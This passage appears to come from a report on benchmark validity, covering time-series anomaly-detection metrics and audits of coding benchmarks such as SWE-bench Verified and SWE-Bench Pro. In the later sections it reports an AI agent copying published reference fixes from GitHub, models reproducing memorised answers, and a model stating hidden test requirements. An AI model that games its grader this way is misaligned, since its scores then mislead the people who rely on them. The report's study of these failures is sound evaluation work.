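### PA%K and range-based scores

Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter version, PA%K, which credits a whole segment only if the detector flags more than *K*% of its readings. It is equivalent to ordinary point adjustment at *K* = 0 and to plain F1 at *K* = 100. With *K* = 20, a random program has to flag more than 20 readings in a segment of 100. To do that reliably, it must flag about 27% of all readings, and at 10% prevalence the resulting false alarms lower its F1 from 0.86 to about 0.43.

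Under PA%K, a detector can still miss part of a segment without penalty, which seems fair when some readings labelled anomalous look normal. An alarm just outside the segment earns no credit. Kim and colleagues suggest averaging F1 over all values of *K* from 0 to 100 to avoid having to choose one. On SWaT, that average was 0.88 for a trained network and 0.41 for random scores.

Tatbul, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Precision and Recall for Time Series*, let the user decide what counts as a good detection. For each real anomaly, recall combines two rewards:

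$$\text{recall} = \alpha \times \text{existence} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{overlap}$$

Existence is 1 if the detector flags any part of the anomaly. Overlap depends on how much it flags, which part, and in how many pieces. Suppose an anomaly has ten readings, α is 0.5, and the detector flags three readings in a row. If every position has the same weight, overlap is 0.3 and recall is 0.65. If the weights fall from 10 for the first reading to 1 for the last, flagging the first three gives a recall of 0.75 and flagging the last three gives 0.55. A penalty for fragments can also divide the overlap by the number of separate pieces.

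Range-based precision averages over the stretches a detector flags, counting each stretch equally whatever its length. Huet and colleagues exploited this on part of the New York taxi series. They took one obvious anomaly and flagged every other reading in it, which produced many tiny stretches with perfect precision. They then flagged everything outside the anomaly, which added only two bad stretches, both very long. This useless output got a range-based F1 of 0.86, while the three real detectors they compared it with got between 0.20 and 0.35.

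Random scores do not produce this pattern, so it matters mainly if someone designs or trains a detector to maximise the score. Even without such tuning, range-based F1 can measure different things in two papers if they use different weights.

### Affiliation scores

Huet and colleagues designed affiliation metrics to give near misses credit without requiring anyone to set a tolerance. The metrics divide the timeline into zones, one around each real event, so that every moment belongs to its nearest event. For each flagged moment, they measure the distance to the event in its zone and calculate the probability that a randomly chosen moment in the zone would be at least that far away. Precision is the average of these probabilities. Recall applies the same calculation to the distance from each moment of the event to the nearest flag.

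Suppose a ten-reading anomaly sits in the middle of a zone of 1,000 readings, and a detector raises a single alarm 50 readings too early, which is five times the anomaly's length. A random reading would be at least that far away about 89% of the time, so precision is 0.89. Recall is about the same, so the detector's overall score is also about 0.89.

The scale also starts high. A program that flags everything gets a precision of about 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. Huet and colleagues say openly that a precision of 0.5 means no better than random, and a reader who knows this can interpret the numbers correctly. A reader who sees only F1 may not. On the taxi data, the adversarial output had an affiliation F1 of 0.70 and the best real detectors had 0.67, although its precision of 0.54 shows that it had hardly located anything. (Plain F1 also put it first there, by 0.42 to 0.32, because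 27% of those readings are anomalous.)

### Volume under the surface

Volume under the surface, or VUS, takes the threshold out of the score as well as the exact boundaries. Boniol, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *VUS*, point out that annotators often can't say precisely where an anomaly starts and ends. VUS therefore adds a buffer on each side of the labelled segment, where a flag earns partial credit. At distance *d* from the boundary, with a buffer of length *b*, the credit is:

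$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{d}{2b}}$$

With a buffer of 20 readings, an alarm 10 readings early gets a credit of 0.87, and one at the edge of the buffer gets 0.71. The calculation also multiplies recall by the share of anomalies that the detector hits at least once, so a detector can't score well by covering one long anomaly and missing the rest. Sweeping the threshold gives a curve for each buffer length, and the volume is the average area under these curves over all lengths up to a maximum. VUS-ROC uses ROC curves, and VUS-PR, the main metric of TSB-AD, uses precision-recall curves.

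VUS applies the same set of buffers to every anomaly, so a short anomaly may get a buffer much longer than itself. Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026), including some of the inventors of VUS, measured this effect on the TSB-AD benchmark in *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*. Random scores averaged a VUS-PR of 0.03 with no buffer and 0.16 with buffers of up to 128 readings. For each anomaly and detector, their new version, AutoVUS, picks the buffer that gives the largest improvement over a random score, which lowers the random average to 0.04.

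One example compares two detectors on a series with three real anomalies. LOF responds only near the anomalies, while SAND's score fluctuates throughout the series and produces a false alarm. Their VUS-PR scores are within 0.09 of each other, but their AutoVUS scores are 0.61 for LOF and 0.26 for SAND. One hand-picked series can't show that AutoVUS ranks detectors better in general.

### The July 2026 stress test

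Most of the evidence for the replacement metrics came from the people who proposed them. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, who had proposed none of them, tried to fool them all with five kinds of anomaly score that contain no information about the data:

- independent random numbers;
- a random walk, in which each score is a small random step from the one before;
- a single spike at a random position;
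- spikes at regular intervals;
- the same score everywhere.

Lyu made ten attempts with each of the first four and one with the constant score, for a total of 41 attempts per series, and compared them with six real detectors, including kNN, LOF, an isolation forest and a PCA-based method. A metric counted as inflated on a series if a no-skill attempt reached at least 90% of the best real detector's score. Lyu called a metric gameable if it was inflated on at least a quarter of the series.

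The main test used the 250 series of the UCR Anomaly Archive, each with one anomaly. The median anomaly is 101 readings long, and the median prevalence is 0.34%. The middle three columns give the share of series on which each metric was inflated.

| Metric | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 | Typical score of one random attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% | 0.68 |
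| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Plain ROC area | 4% | 25% | 60% | 0.50 |
| PA%K, *K* = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% | 0.02 |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% | 0.009 |
| Plain precision-recall area | 2% | 5% | 8% | 0.006 |
| PA%K, *K* = 20 | 1% | 4% | 7% | 0.05 |
| Range-based F1 | 1% | 3% | 6% | 0.009 |

No replacement metric was gameable with a single attempt, whereas point-adjusted F1, which Lyu included for comparison, was gameable almost from the first attempt. The replacements therefore fixed the original problem for anyone who runs a detector once and reports the result.

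Taking the best of three attempts was enough to game affiliation F1, while the ROC-based metrics required about ten. With all 41 attempts, point-adjusted F1 was inflated on about 76% of series, and affiliation F1 on even more. VUS-ROC was inflated on 131 series where VUS-PR was not, and the reverse never happened, although the same software package computes both and papers often treat them as interchangeable.

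On the series where affiliation F1 and the ROC metrics failed, the best of the six real detectors typically scored between 0.97 and 1.00, so these failures can hardly be blamed on weak detectors. Weak detectors do explain the few failures of the precision-recall metrics, which mostly occurred on series where the real detectors also scored close to zero. They also explain why another metric, the precision-recall area with a single fixed buffer, failed on 52% of the series, since real detectors scored below 0.6 on every one of those.

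### Why repeated tries raise ROC scores

The random walk was the most effective way to get misleadingly high scores on the ROC metrics. Its score drifts slowly, so all the readings in a short anomaly get similar scores, and the whole anomaly ranks at a random position among the readings in the series. If the anomaly scores higher than 70% of normal readings, the ROC area is about 0.70.

If the anomaly is equally likely to fall at any rank, one random walk has an average ROC area of 0.50, but the best of ten averages 0.91. Even that best walk has low precision, because about 9% of normal readings still score higher than the anomaly. At a prevalence of 0.34%, that is about 27 normal readings for every anomalous one, so a threshold low enough to flag the whole anomaly has a precision of about 0.04. Lyu's results are very close, with a median ROC area of 0.90 and a median precision-recall area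 of 0.03 for the best no-skill attempt.

Affiliation F1 rises for a different reason. A single random attempt scores about 0.68, and an alarm can raise the score further without being very close to the anomaly. When Lyu shifted perfect detections away from the true anomaly, affiliation F1 stayed within 90% of the best real detector's score even at four times the typical anomaly length, the largest shift tested. The ROC metrics stayed within that range for shifts of up to twice the typical length, and most of the other metrics only up to half the typical length.

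Precision-recall scores offer protection only when anomalies are rare. At a prevalence of 10%, the lucky walk would have a precision of about 0.55 instead of 0.04. Lyu repeated the test on other datasets, and VUS-PR became gameable only on the Numenta collection, which has the highest median prevalence. The table shows the share of series on which the best of 41 attempts inflated the score.

| Dataset | Series | Median prevalence | Affiliation F1 | VUS-ROC | VUS-PR |
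|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCR | 250 | 0.34% | 98% | 60% | 8% |
| SMAP | 40 | 2.1% | 85% | 42% | 5% |
| SMD | 28 | 3.3% | 7% | 0% | 4% |
| MSL | 22 | 6.6% | 77% | 41% | 9% |
| Numenta | 52 | 10.0% | 60% | 62% | 25% |

Anomaly prevalence only partly explains which metrics are gameable, since MSL has more anomalies than SMD but its VUS-PR is still fairly hard to game. Random scores could not game any of the three metrics on SMD because the real detectors scored too high for them to match. With only one random attempt, no metric was gameable on any of these datasets.

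The figures for 41 attempts are a worst case, because the test picks the best attempt separately for each series. A researcher who must use one random seed for a whole benchmark would gain far less. Over 250 series, the average ROC area of a random walk varies by only about 0.02 between seeds, so the best of 41 seeds would average about 0.54. The gain is larger when a paper reports only a few series, or when its authors choose a seed or setting for each series.

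Lyu argues that the test gives a lower bound on what researchers could gain by trying many seeds of a partly skilled detector. This claim seems too strong, because a trained detector may produce much the same output from every seed, in which case choosing the best seed would gain little. The recommendation to report the number of runs behind a score is sensible either way.

### When one early alarm is enough

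People who run monitoring systems have good reason to want lenient scoring. If an engineer gets an alarm two minutes into an outage, it doesn't matter whether the detector also flags the next three hours. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024), a benchmark designed around industrial practice, therefore defends point adjustment as a closer match than plain F1 to how real-time systems are used.

The same work also identifies a flaw in point adjustment, which counts a detected incident once for every reading in it but counts a false alarm only once. A detector that finds one incident of eight readings and raises two false alarms has an adjusted precision of 0.8, although two of its three alarms were false. *TimeSeriesBench* instead counts each incident as one event, which makes precision 1/3. Under this rule, the F1 of the derivation's random program falls from 0.85 to about 0.09.

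*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends the composite F-score for cases where one warning during an anomaly is enough. It combines recall, measured as the share of anomalies the detector flags at least once, with precision over individual readings. The random program still has a recall of 0.87, but its precision is 0.10, so its score is 0.18. Huet and colleagues note that someone could still deliberately inflate the score by flagging all of one long, obvious anomaly to raise precision and then scattering a few very short flags over the rest of the series.

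Neither rule accounts for when the alarm comes. *TimeSeriesBench* also uses a delay limit, which credits an incident only if the detector flags one of its first *k* readings. With a limit of ten, the random program has ten chances to hit a segment of 100 readings instead of 100 chances. Its adjusted F1 falls from 0.85 to 0.27, but a higher flag rate would raise it to 0.52, as in the first row of the table of segment lengths. A delay limit therefore works best together with event counting, which reduces the program's score to about 0.02. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) replaces the fixed limit with credit that shrinks as the alarm gets later.

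### Which score suits which use

The choice of metric can change which detector ranks first. In Lyu's test, the metrics mostly gave similar rankings of the six real detectors, with an average Kendall's coefficient of 0.68 per series. But on 84% of the series, the replacement metrics did not all rank the same detector first. The 84% figure is rough because the test included only six detectors, and some of the differences may be between detectors that performed almost equally well.

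Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, suggest starting from what the user needs, such as early warning, tolerance of uncertain labels or fewer false alarms for staff to check. For the scores above, that approach gives roughly the following choices.

| What the user needs | Suitable score | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
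| One alarm at any time during an incident | Event counting or the composite F-score | A late alarm earns full credit |
| An alarm early enough to act on | Event counting with a delay limit, or range-based recall weighted towards the start | Someone has to set the limit or the weights |
| The exact extent of a fault, for example to delete corrupted data | Plain F1, or PA%K with a high *K* | Imprecise labels penalise good detectors |
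| A comparison of detectors before anyone has set a threshold | VUS-PR | Long buffers and high prevalence raise random scores |
| How far off each alarm was | Affiliation distances in minutes or hours | Converting them to F1 makes weak detectors look good |

Earlier detection is not always better. Tatbul and colleagues give the example of a missile-firing system, which should wait until it is certain because nobody can undo a launch. In a self-driving car, braking too early startles the passengers and braking too late causes a crash, so detections in the middle of the anomaly's range should score highest.

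The most useful figures for the pump operator may be the share of failures the detector catches in time to act and the number of false alarms it raises each week. Averaging the two into one score hides the operator's decision about how many unnecessary inspections to accept to save one pump.

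## Software tests as graders of coding ability

When software tests serve as the grader, a task usually counts as solved only if the model's code passes all of them. Those tests were written for a particular purpose, which in the best-known coding benchmark was to check one programmer's solution. Grading with them can therefore be less objective than it seems, even though the code is run rather than compared with an answer key.

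### How a bug report becomes a task

SWE-bench came out in 2023. According to *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), it has 2,294 tasks, each scored as pass or fail. The tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each starts with an issue, a bug report or request posted on the project's GitHub page. A programmer wrote a fix and tests for it, and the project's maintainers merged both into the official code.

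To make a task, the benchmark's builders take the code as it was just before the merge. They give this code and the text of the issue to an agent, a language model that can read files and run commands. The agent has to solve the issue by writing a patch, or set of edits, without seeing the programmer's solution (the reference fix) or the tests.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two sets of tests, both of which a patch must pass. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the reference fix is applied, so they should show whether the patch solves the problem. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the reference fix, so they should show whether the patch has broken anything else.

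The programmer who wrote the tests only needed them to confirm one fix, so they can reject other reasonable ones. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, a web framework. A date field crashes when someone submits a very large year, and the only change requested in the issue is to stop the crash. An agent could reasonably return the submitted values, as the field already does with other invalid dates, but the test accepts only the text "0-0-0". In another task, the issue reports that an option has no effect, but the test requires a warning whose exact wording the maintainers settled in a discussion the agent can't see.

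Tests can also be too weak and accept a wrong patch. Suppose a model writes a correct patch for a share *c* of the tasks, the tests reject a correct patch with probability *r*, and they accept a wrong one with probability *w*. Its score is:

$$s = c(1 - r) + (1 - c)\,w$$

If tests reject 10% of correct patches (*r* = 0.10) and accept 20% of wrong ones (*w* = 0.20), a model that is right on 70% of tasks scores 69%. The score is close to the true rate because the errors nearly cancel. In every 100 tasks, the tests misgrade 13, rejecting 7 correct patches and accepting 6 wrong ones. Weaker models gain more when tests accept wrong patches, and stronger models lose more when tests reject correct ones, so a model that is right on 40% of tasks scores 48% and one that is right on 95% scores 86.5%.

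### Screening for SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI suspected that SWE-bench underestimated models' coding ability, so it had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. For each task, three developers rated from 0 to 3 how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave a rating of 2 or more on either question or reported another major problem.

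The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks and released 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new version, compared with 16% on the original. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that many of the dropped tasks were unfair and not just hard.

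### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 the best score on Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models. For the paper, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

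They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82. In about 49, the tests enforced details of the reference fix. One of these tasks comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for pylint's diagrams to show declared types. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails at the import, before any test of its behavior runs.

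In about 26 other tasks, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. For example, one task came from a change to sympy, a mathematics library, that fixed three separate issues. The task describes only one of them, a missing root of an equation, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue and failed on the other two. The last 7 or so tasks had miscellaneous faults.

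The 82 faulty tasks that OpenAI found make up 16% of the benchmark. The true share is probably higher, because OpenAI left 362 tasks unaudited. Its audit, like most of the physics audits, concentrated on failures, so it probably missed most tasks with weak tests. If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible to pass, no model could score above 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time, but models were passing some of them.

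### Reference fixes from memory

A model can pass an unfair test if it has already seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models about every task in Verified, with up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. Given a short piece of one issue, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that another fix had changed, and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of an issue and the complete fix from only the task's identifier.

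GPT-5 could see the reference fixes and could have revealed parts of them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest examples for such leaks. The examples are good evidence of contamination, meaning that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training. They don't show how much contamination raised scores. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to pass tasks they had seen, but doesn't quantify the effect.

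### SWE-Bench Pro and the retracted advice

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to use SWE-Bench Pro. The public part of Pro has 731 tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages, with longer descriptions written by people. When OpenAI tested whether models had memorized Pro, none could reproduce a complete fix.

The day after this advice appeared, a forum post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described a full audit that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. OpenAI retracted the recommendation later in 2026, by October at the latest, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

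For this second audit, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents that could run the code examined each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30% broken and sorts the faults into four types. The last two examples in the table come from *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a later repair of the benchmark by Dan, Da and colleagues (2026).

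| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Tests import a function by a name missing from the issue (pylint) | Correct patches fail |
| Underspecified prompt | Tests cover two bugs missing from the description (sympy) | Correct patches fail |
| Low-coverage tests | Tests of a new cache check only how it handles errors | A cache that stores nothing passes |
| Misleading prompt | Instructions specify one type of input and the tests supply another | Patches that follow the instructions fail |

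### How models scored 80% with 30% of the tasks broken

The best score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher score means passing 587 of the 731 tasks, which is only possible if some of the tasks counted as broken can still be passed. The engineers counted 249 broken tasks and 482 sound ones, so a model that solved every sound task would still have had to pass 105 broken ones to reach that score. By the agents' lower count of 200 broken tasks, it would have had to pass 56.

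Some of these passes come from low-coverage tests, which make a task easier to pass. The engineers judged low coverage to be the main fault in about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark.

A model can also pass a strict test by guessing what the programmer would have done, since projects tend to have conventions for names and error messages. Aggarwal and Hu judged the tests for some Verified tasks too strict. The 30 best systems on Verified passed an average of 31% of those tasks, compared with 88% of the others.

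Some agents found the published fix. Dan and colleagues caught one leading model copying reference fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because of such copying. The published figures do not show how much guessing, memory, copying and weak tests each contributed to the 80.3%.

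### Wrong patches that pass

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, measured how often weak tests let wrong patches through on SWE-bench Verified. They added tests for code that the original tests did not reach, then generated plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.8% of the top 30 systems' previously passing patches. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

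Earlier estimates were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which 12.75% of an early GPT-4 agent's patches were wrong but passed the tests, and another in which 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems were wrong.

The stronger tests may also have rejected some correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests also enforced details of the reference fix. Any such tests they missed would make the 19.8% figure too high.

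Aggarwal and Hu made the opposite correction. They had a language model loosen the strict tests, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them. Of these, 61% passed. Counting them as solved would raise each of the top 30 scores by 7 to 12 points. That is probably too generous, because loosening a test can also let wrong patches through. When they forced the model to loosen tests that had seemed fair, 29% of the failed patches passed.

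These corrections are large and in opposite directions, so a system's score could be roughly right even if the grader misjudged many of its patches.

### Passing the tests and merging the code

Maintainers may reject a patch that works, because they also want code that is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with human review.

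In the first comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the patches and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not implement the core function correctly. The reviewers estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the average time taken by the original work. Both projects have high standards, so the results might be better on other projects.

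For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches from five models without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores on average. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

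Some of the rejected patches had poor style, while others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem. The models had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the patch after review. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. With so few issues, the true share could be as high as about 18%. Aggarwal and Hu's figure of 61% is much higher, but it covers only tasks whose tests they had already flagged as too strict, and a patch must meet a higher standard to satisfy a maintainer than to pass a loosened test.

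### Automated audits and changes in rank

Reviews by engineers are expensive, and several groups now use AI agents to audit benchmarks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (May 2026), Wang, Bianchi and colleagues audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. Human reviewers checked a sample of these findings and agreed fully with 73% and at least partly with 91%.

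Wang and colleagues then recalculated the public leaderboard for Verified without the flagged tasks. When they removed every task with a major or minor fault, the top three systems kept their places, but others moved by up to eight. One rose from 15th to 7th and another fell from 5th to 13th, though their new scores were only half a point apart, at 88.0% and 87.5%. Less than a point separated 4th place from 15th. Removing only the tasks with major faults moved most systems by two places or fewer. The audit gives little reason to doubt the larger differences between systems, although the order of closely matched ones was never very reliable.

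Estimates of how many tasks are faulty vary widely, largely because they count different things. The table includes an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation.

| Estimate | What it counts | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Major faults visible without running the task | 4% | 12% |
| Epoch AI | Incorrect, ambiguous or impossible tasks | 5–10% | – |
| OpenAI | Faults that reviewers confirmed | 16%, if unaudited tasks are sound | 27–34% |
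| Aggarwal and Hu | Tests stricter than the description | 23% | 35% |
| Dan and colleagues | Tasks repaired or removed for any reason | – | 66% |

Aggarwal and Hu had two language models judge each task and flagged it only if both rated its tests too strict. On tasks that earlier evidence had classified, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. Dan and colleagues' figure is the highest partly because about half of their 480 changes were to the grading setup, such as scripts that ran irrelevant tests.

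Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that no one should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaner set of tasks.

### Repairing the tasks

SWE-Bench Pro V2, released in October 2026, has 642 tasks. Dan and colleagues removed 89 of the original 731 and repaired 391. If a test required something missing from the instructions, they usually added it to them. A second engineer who had never seen the task then tried to solve it from the new text, and the team kept the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

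Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the repaired benchmark, which shows that nearly all the tasks can now be solved. The score may be slightly inflated, because the team found some of the faults by studying failures of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. However, only 39 of the 200 tasks flagged in the last round of audits came from that search.

The repairs also changed what the benchmark measures. Real bug reports omit details, so a programmer has to work out what the maintainers would want. A task that states every requirement tests only the narrower skill of carrying out a complete specification.

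Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tries to measure whether a patch is good enough to merge. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote the criteria, and a patch that fails an essential one scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, 45.5%. The tasks are larger than in earlier versions, so stricter grading is not the only reason scores are low. Cognition sells its own coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in how such agents are compared.

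OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. This would avoid reusing tests written for an existing fix, but people who write tasks from scratch also leave out requirements. *TestJack* (2026) found underspecified prompts in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark whose authors wrote and reviewed the prompts themselves.

Agent benchmarks outside programming have similar faults. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) examines nine that test whether models can apply written rules. In one task, an agent must tell managers what some equipment costs and whether their budget covers it. The grader gives full marks to a reply with the right total but the wrong verdict on the budget. Another grader deletes decimal points, so it reads a correct tax bill of $259,487.13 as almost $26 million. Fixing that grader raised three models'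 acceptance rates by more than 80 percentage points each.

### Real progress on a faulty benchmark

Faulty tasks cannot explain the whole rise in SWE-bench Verified scores. The benchmark's tasks, including the faulty ones, stayed the same from 2024 to 2026. Between GPT-4o's 33.2% and the later score of 74.9%, the best systems gained about 209 tasks, far more than the 82 that OpenAI found faulty.

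METR's maintainers also accepted more patches from newer models than from older ones. The acceptance rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the evidence for that difference is weak, and it is not significant among models that were the best available at release. Memorisation could have helped here too, since a maintainer would probably accept a memorised reference fix.

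The later gains are much harder to interpret. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% amounts to 30 tasks, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had thought almost impossible to solve without inside knowledge.

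## Leaked answers and repeatedly used test sets

A test set measures performance on new cases only if nothing about the model depends on it. This condition can fail through contamination, in which test items or their answers enter the training data, as with the SWE-bench fixes that several models could reproduce. It can also fail through adaptive overfitting, in which the items stay out of the training data but researchers try many methods on the same test set and keep whatever scores well. For example, the developers of a pump-fault detector might accidentally train it on the test recordings, or they might try 500 settings and publish the one that happened to score best on the fifty pumps in the test set.

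### Searching the training data

The simplest leak is an exact copy of a test item in the training data. Most benchmarks are public and language models train on text from the web, so copies get in unless developers filter them out. Paraphrases are also leaks, because a model that has learned to solve one version of a problem can solve the other. A model may also have trained on the sources of the test items, and it is harder to judge whether that counts as a leak. A legal model should have trained on the law, but the web page a competition problem came from may also contain the worked solution.

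Developers can search their training data for overlap with a benchmark. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for 13-word sequences that appeared in both. Searches like this find exact copies but miss most paraphrases.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for paraphrases of test items in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. They turned about 260 GB of text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. They took the closest matches to each test item and had a language model judge whether each match posed the same problem. One item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contain a function that does this by a different method.

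They found at least one such duplicate for every MBPP item and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The MBPP figure partly reflects how ordinary the exercises are, since any large collection of Python code will contain functions that flatten lists. The CodeForces figure is less certain because the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates in a hand-checked sample. Each problem had hundreds of candidates, so some may have only false matches. A second model rechecked the flagged pairs to reduce this risk. However, the search covered only 1% of the pretraining data, so it probably missed many real duplicates.

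It also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since fixed the error.

### Letting a model continue the test

Outsiders usually can't see a model's training data, but the model's output can reveal some of it. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. If it then reproduced a different test item word for word, with the options and the correct answer, they counted that item as leaked. The table shows the share of leaked items on five of their 20 benchmarks.

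| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

Baidu's ERNIE reproduced HumanEval problems in their original order, including the misspelling "examble". WinoGrande's sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model given one can write the other, and the WinoGrande figures are therefore not evidence of a leak. A score of 0% doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained on the items, because it may have trained on them without reproducing them.

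Qin and colleagues then rescored the models, giving no credit for leaked items. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first place to last. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

Counting every leaked item as wrong is harsher than the evidence supports, since ERNIE might have solved many of them anyway. This rule lowers its GSM8K score from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the items had not leaked, so ERNIE solved about 86% of those. If those items were new to the model, the leak raised its score by about 5 points, not 74. But ERNIE may have trained on them too, so these figures don't measure how well it would do on new problems.

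A model may also have seen the tests that grade its work. On 9 of 63 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests. The earlier Kimi-K3 did so on one task. An automatic judge made these counts, and a model could have guessed some of the requirements without having seen the tests. For example, one task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and its hidden requirements were the permitted ranges of the four voices, which music textbooks commonly cover.

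### GSM1k, a freshly written parallel test

Researchers can estimate how much a leak inflates scores by writing a new test that closely matches the old one and comparing scores on the two. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K. The models it tested are long out of date, but its design is still a good example to follow.

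GSM1k has 1,205 problems written entirely by people. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed a given number of steps. Other workers then solved the problems without seeing the intended answers, and the team discarded any problem on which the answers differed. Of the 2,108 problems written, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team removed 170 of these so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K.

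Comparing scores on GSM8K and GSM1k is fair only if the two tests are equally hard. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, they solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, also did about equally well on both tests.

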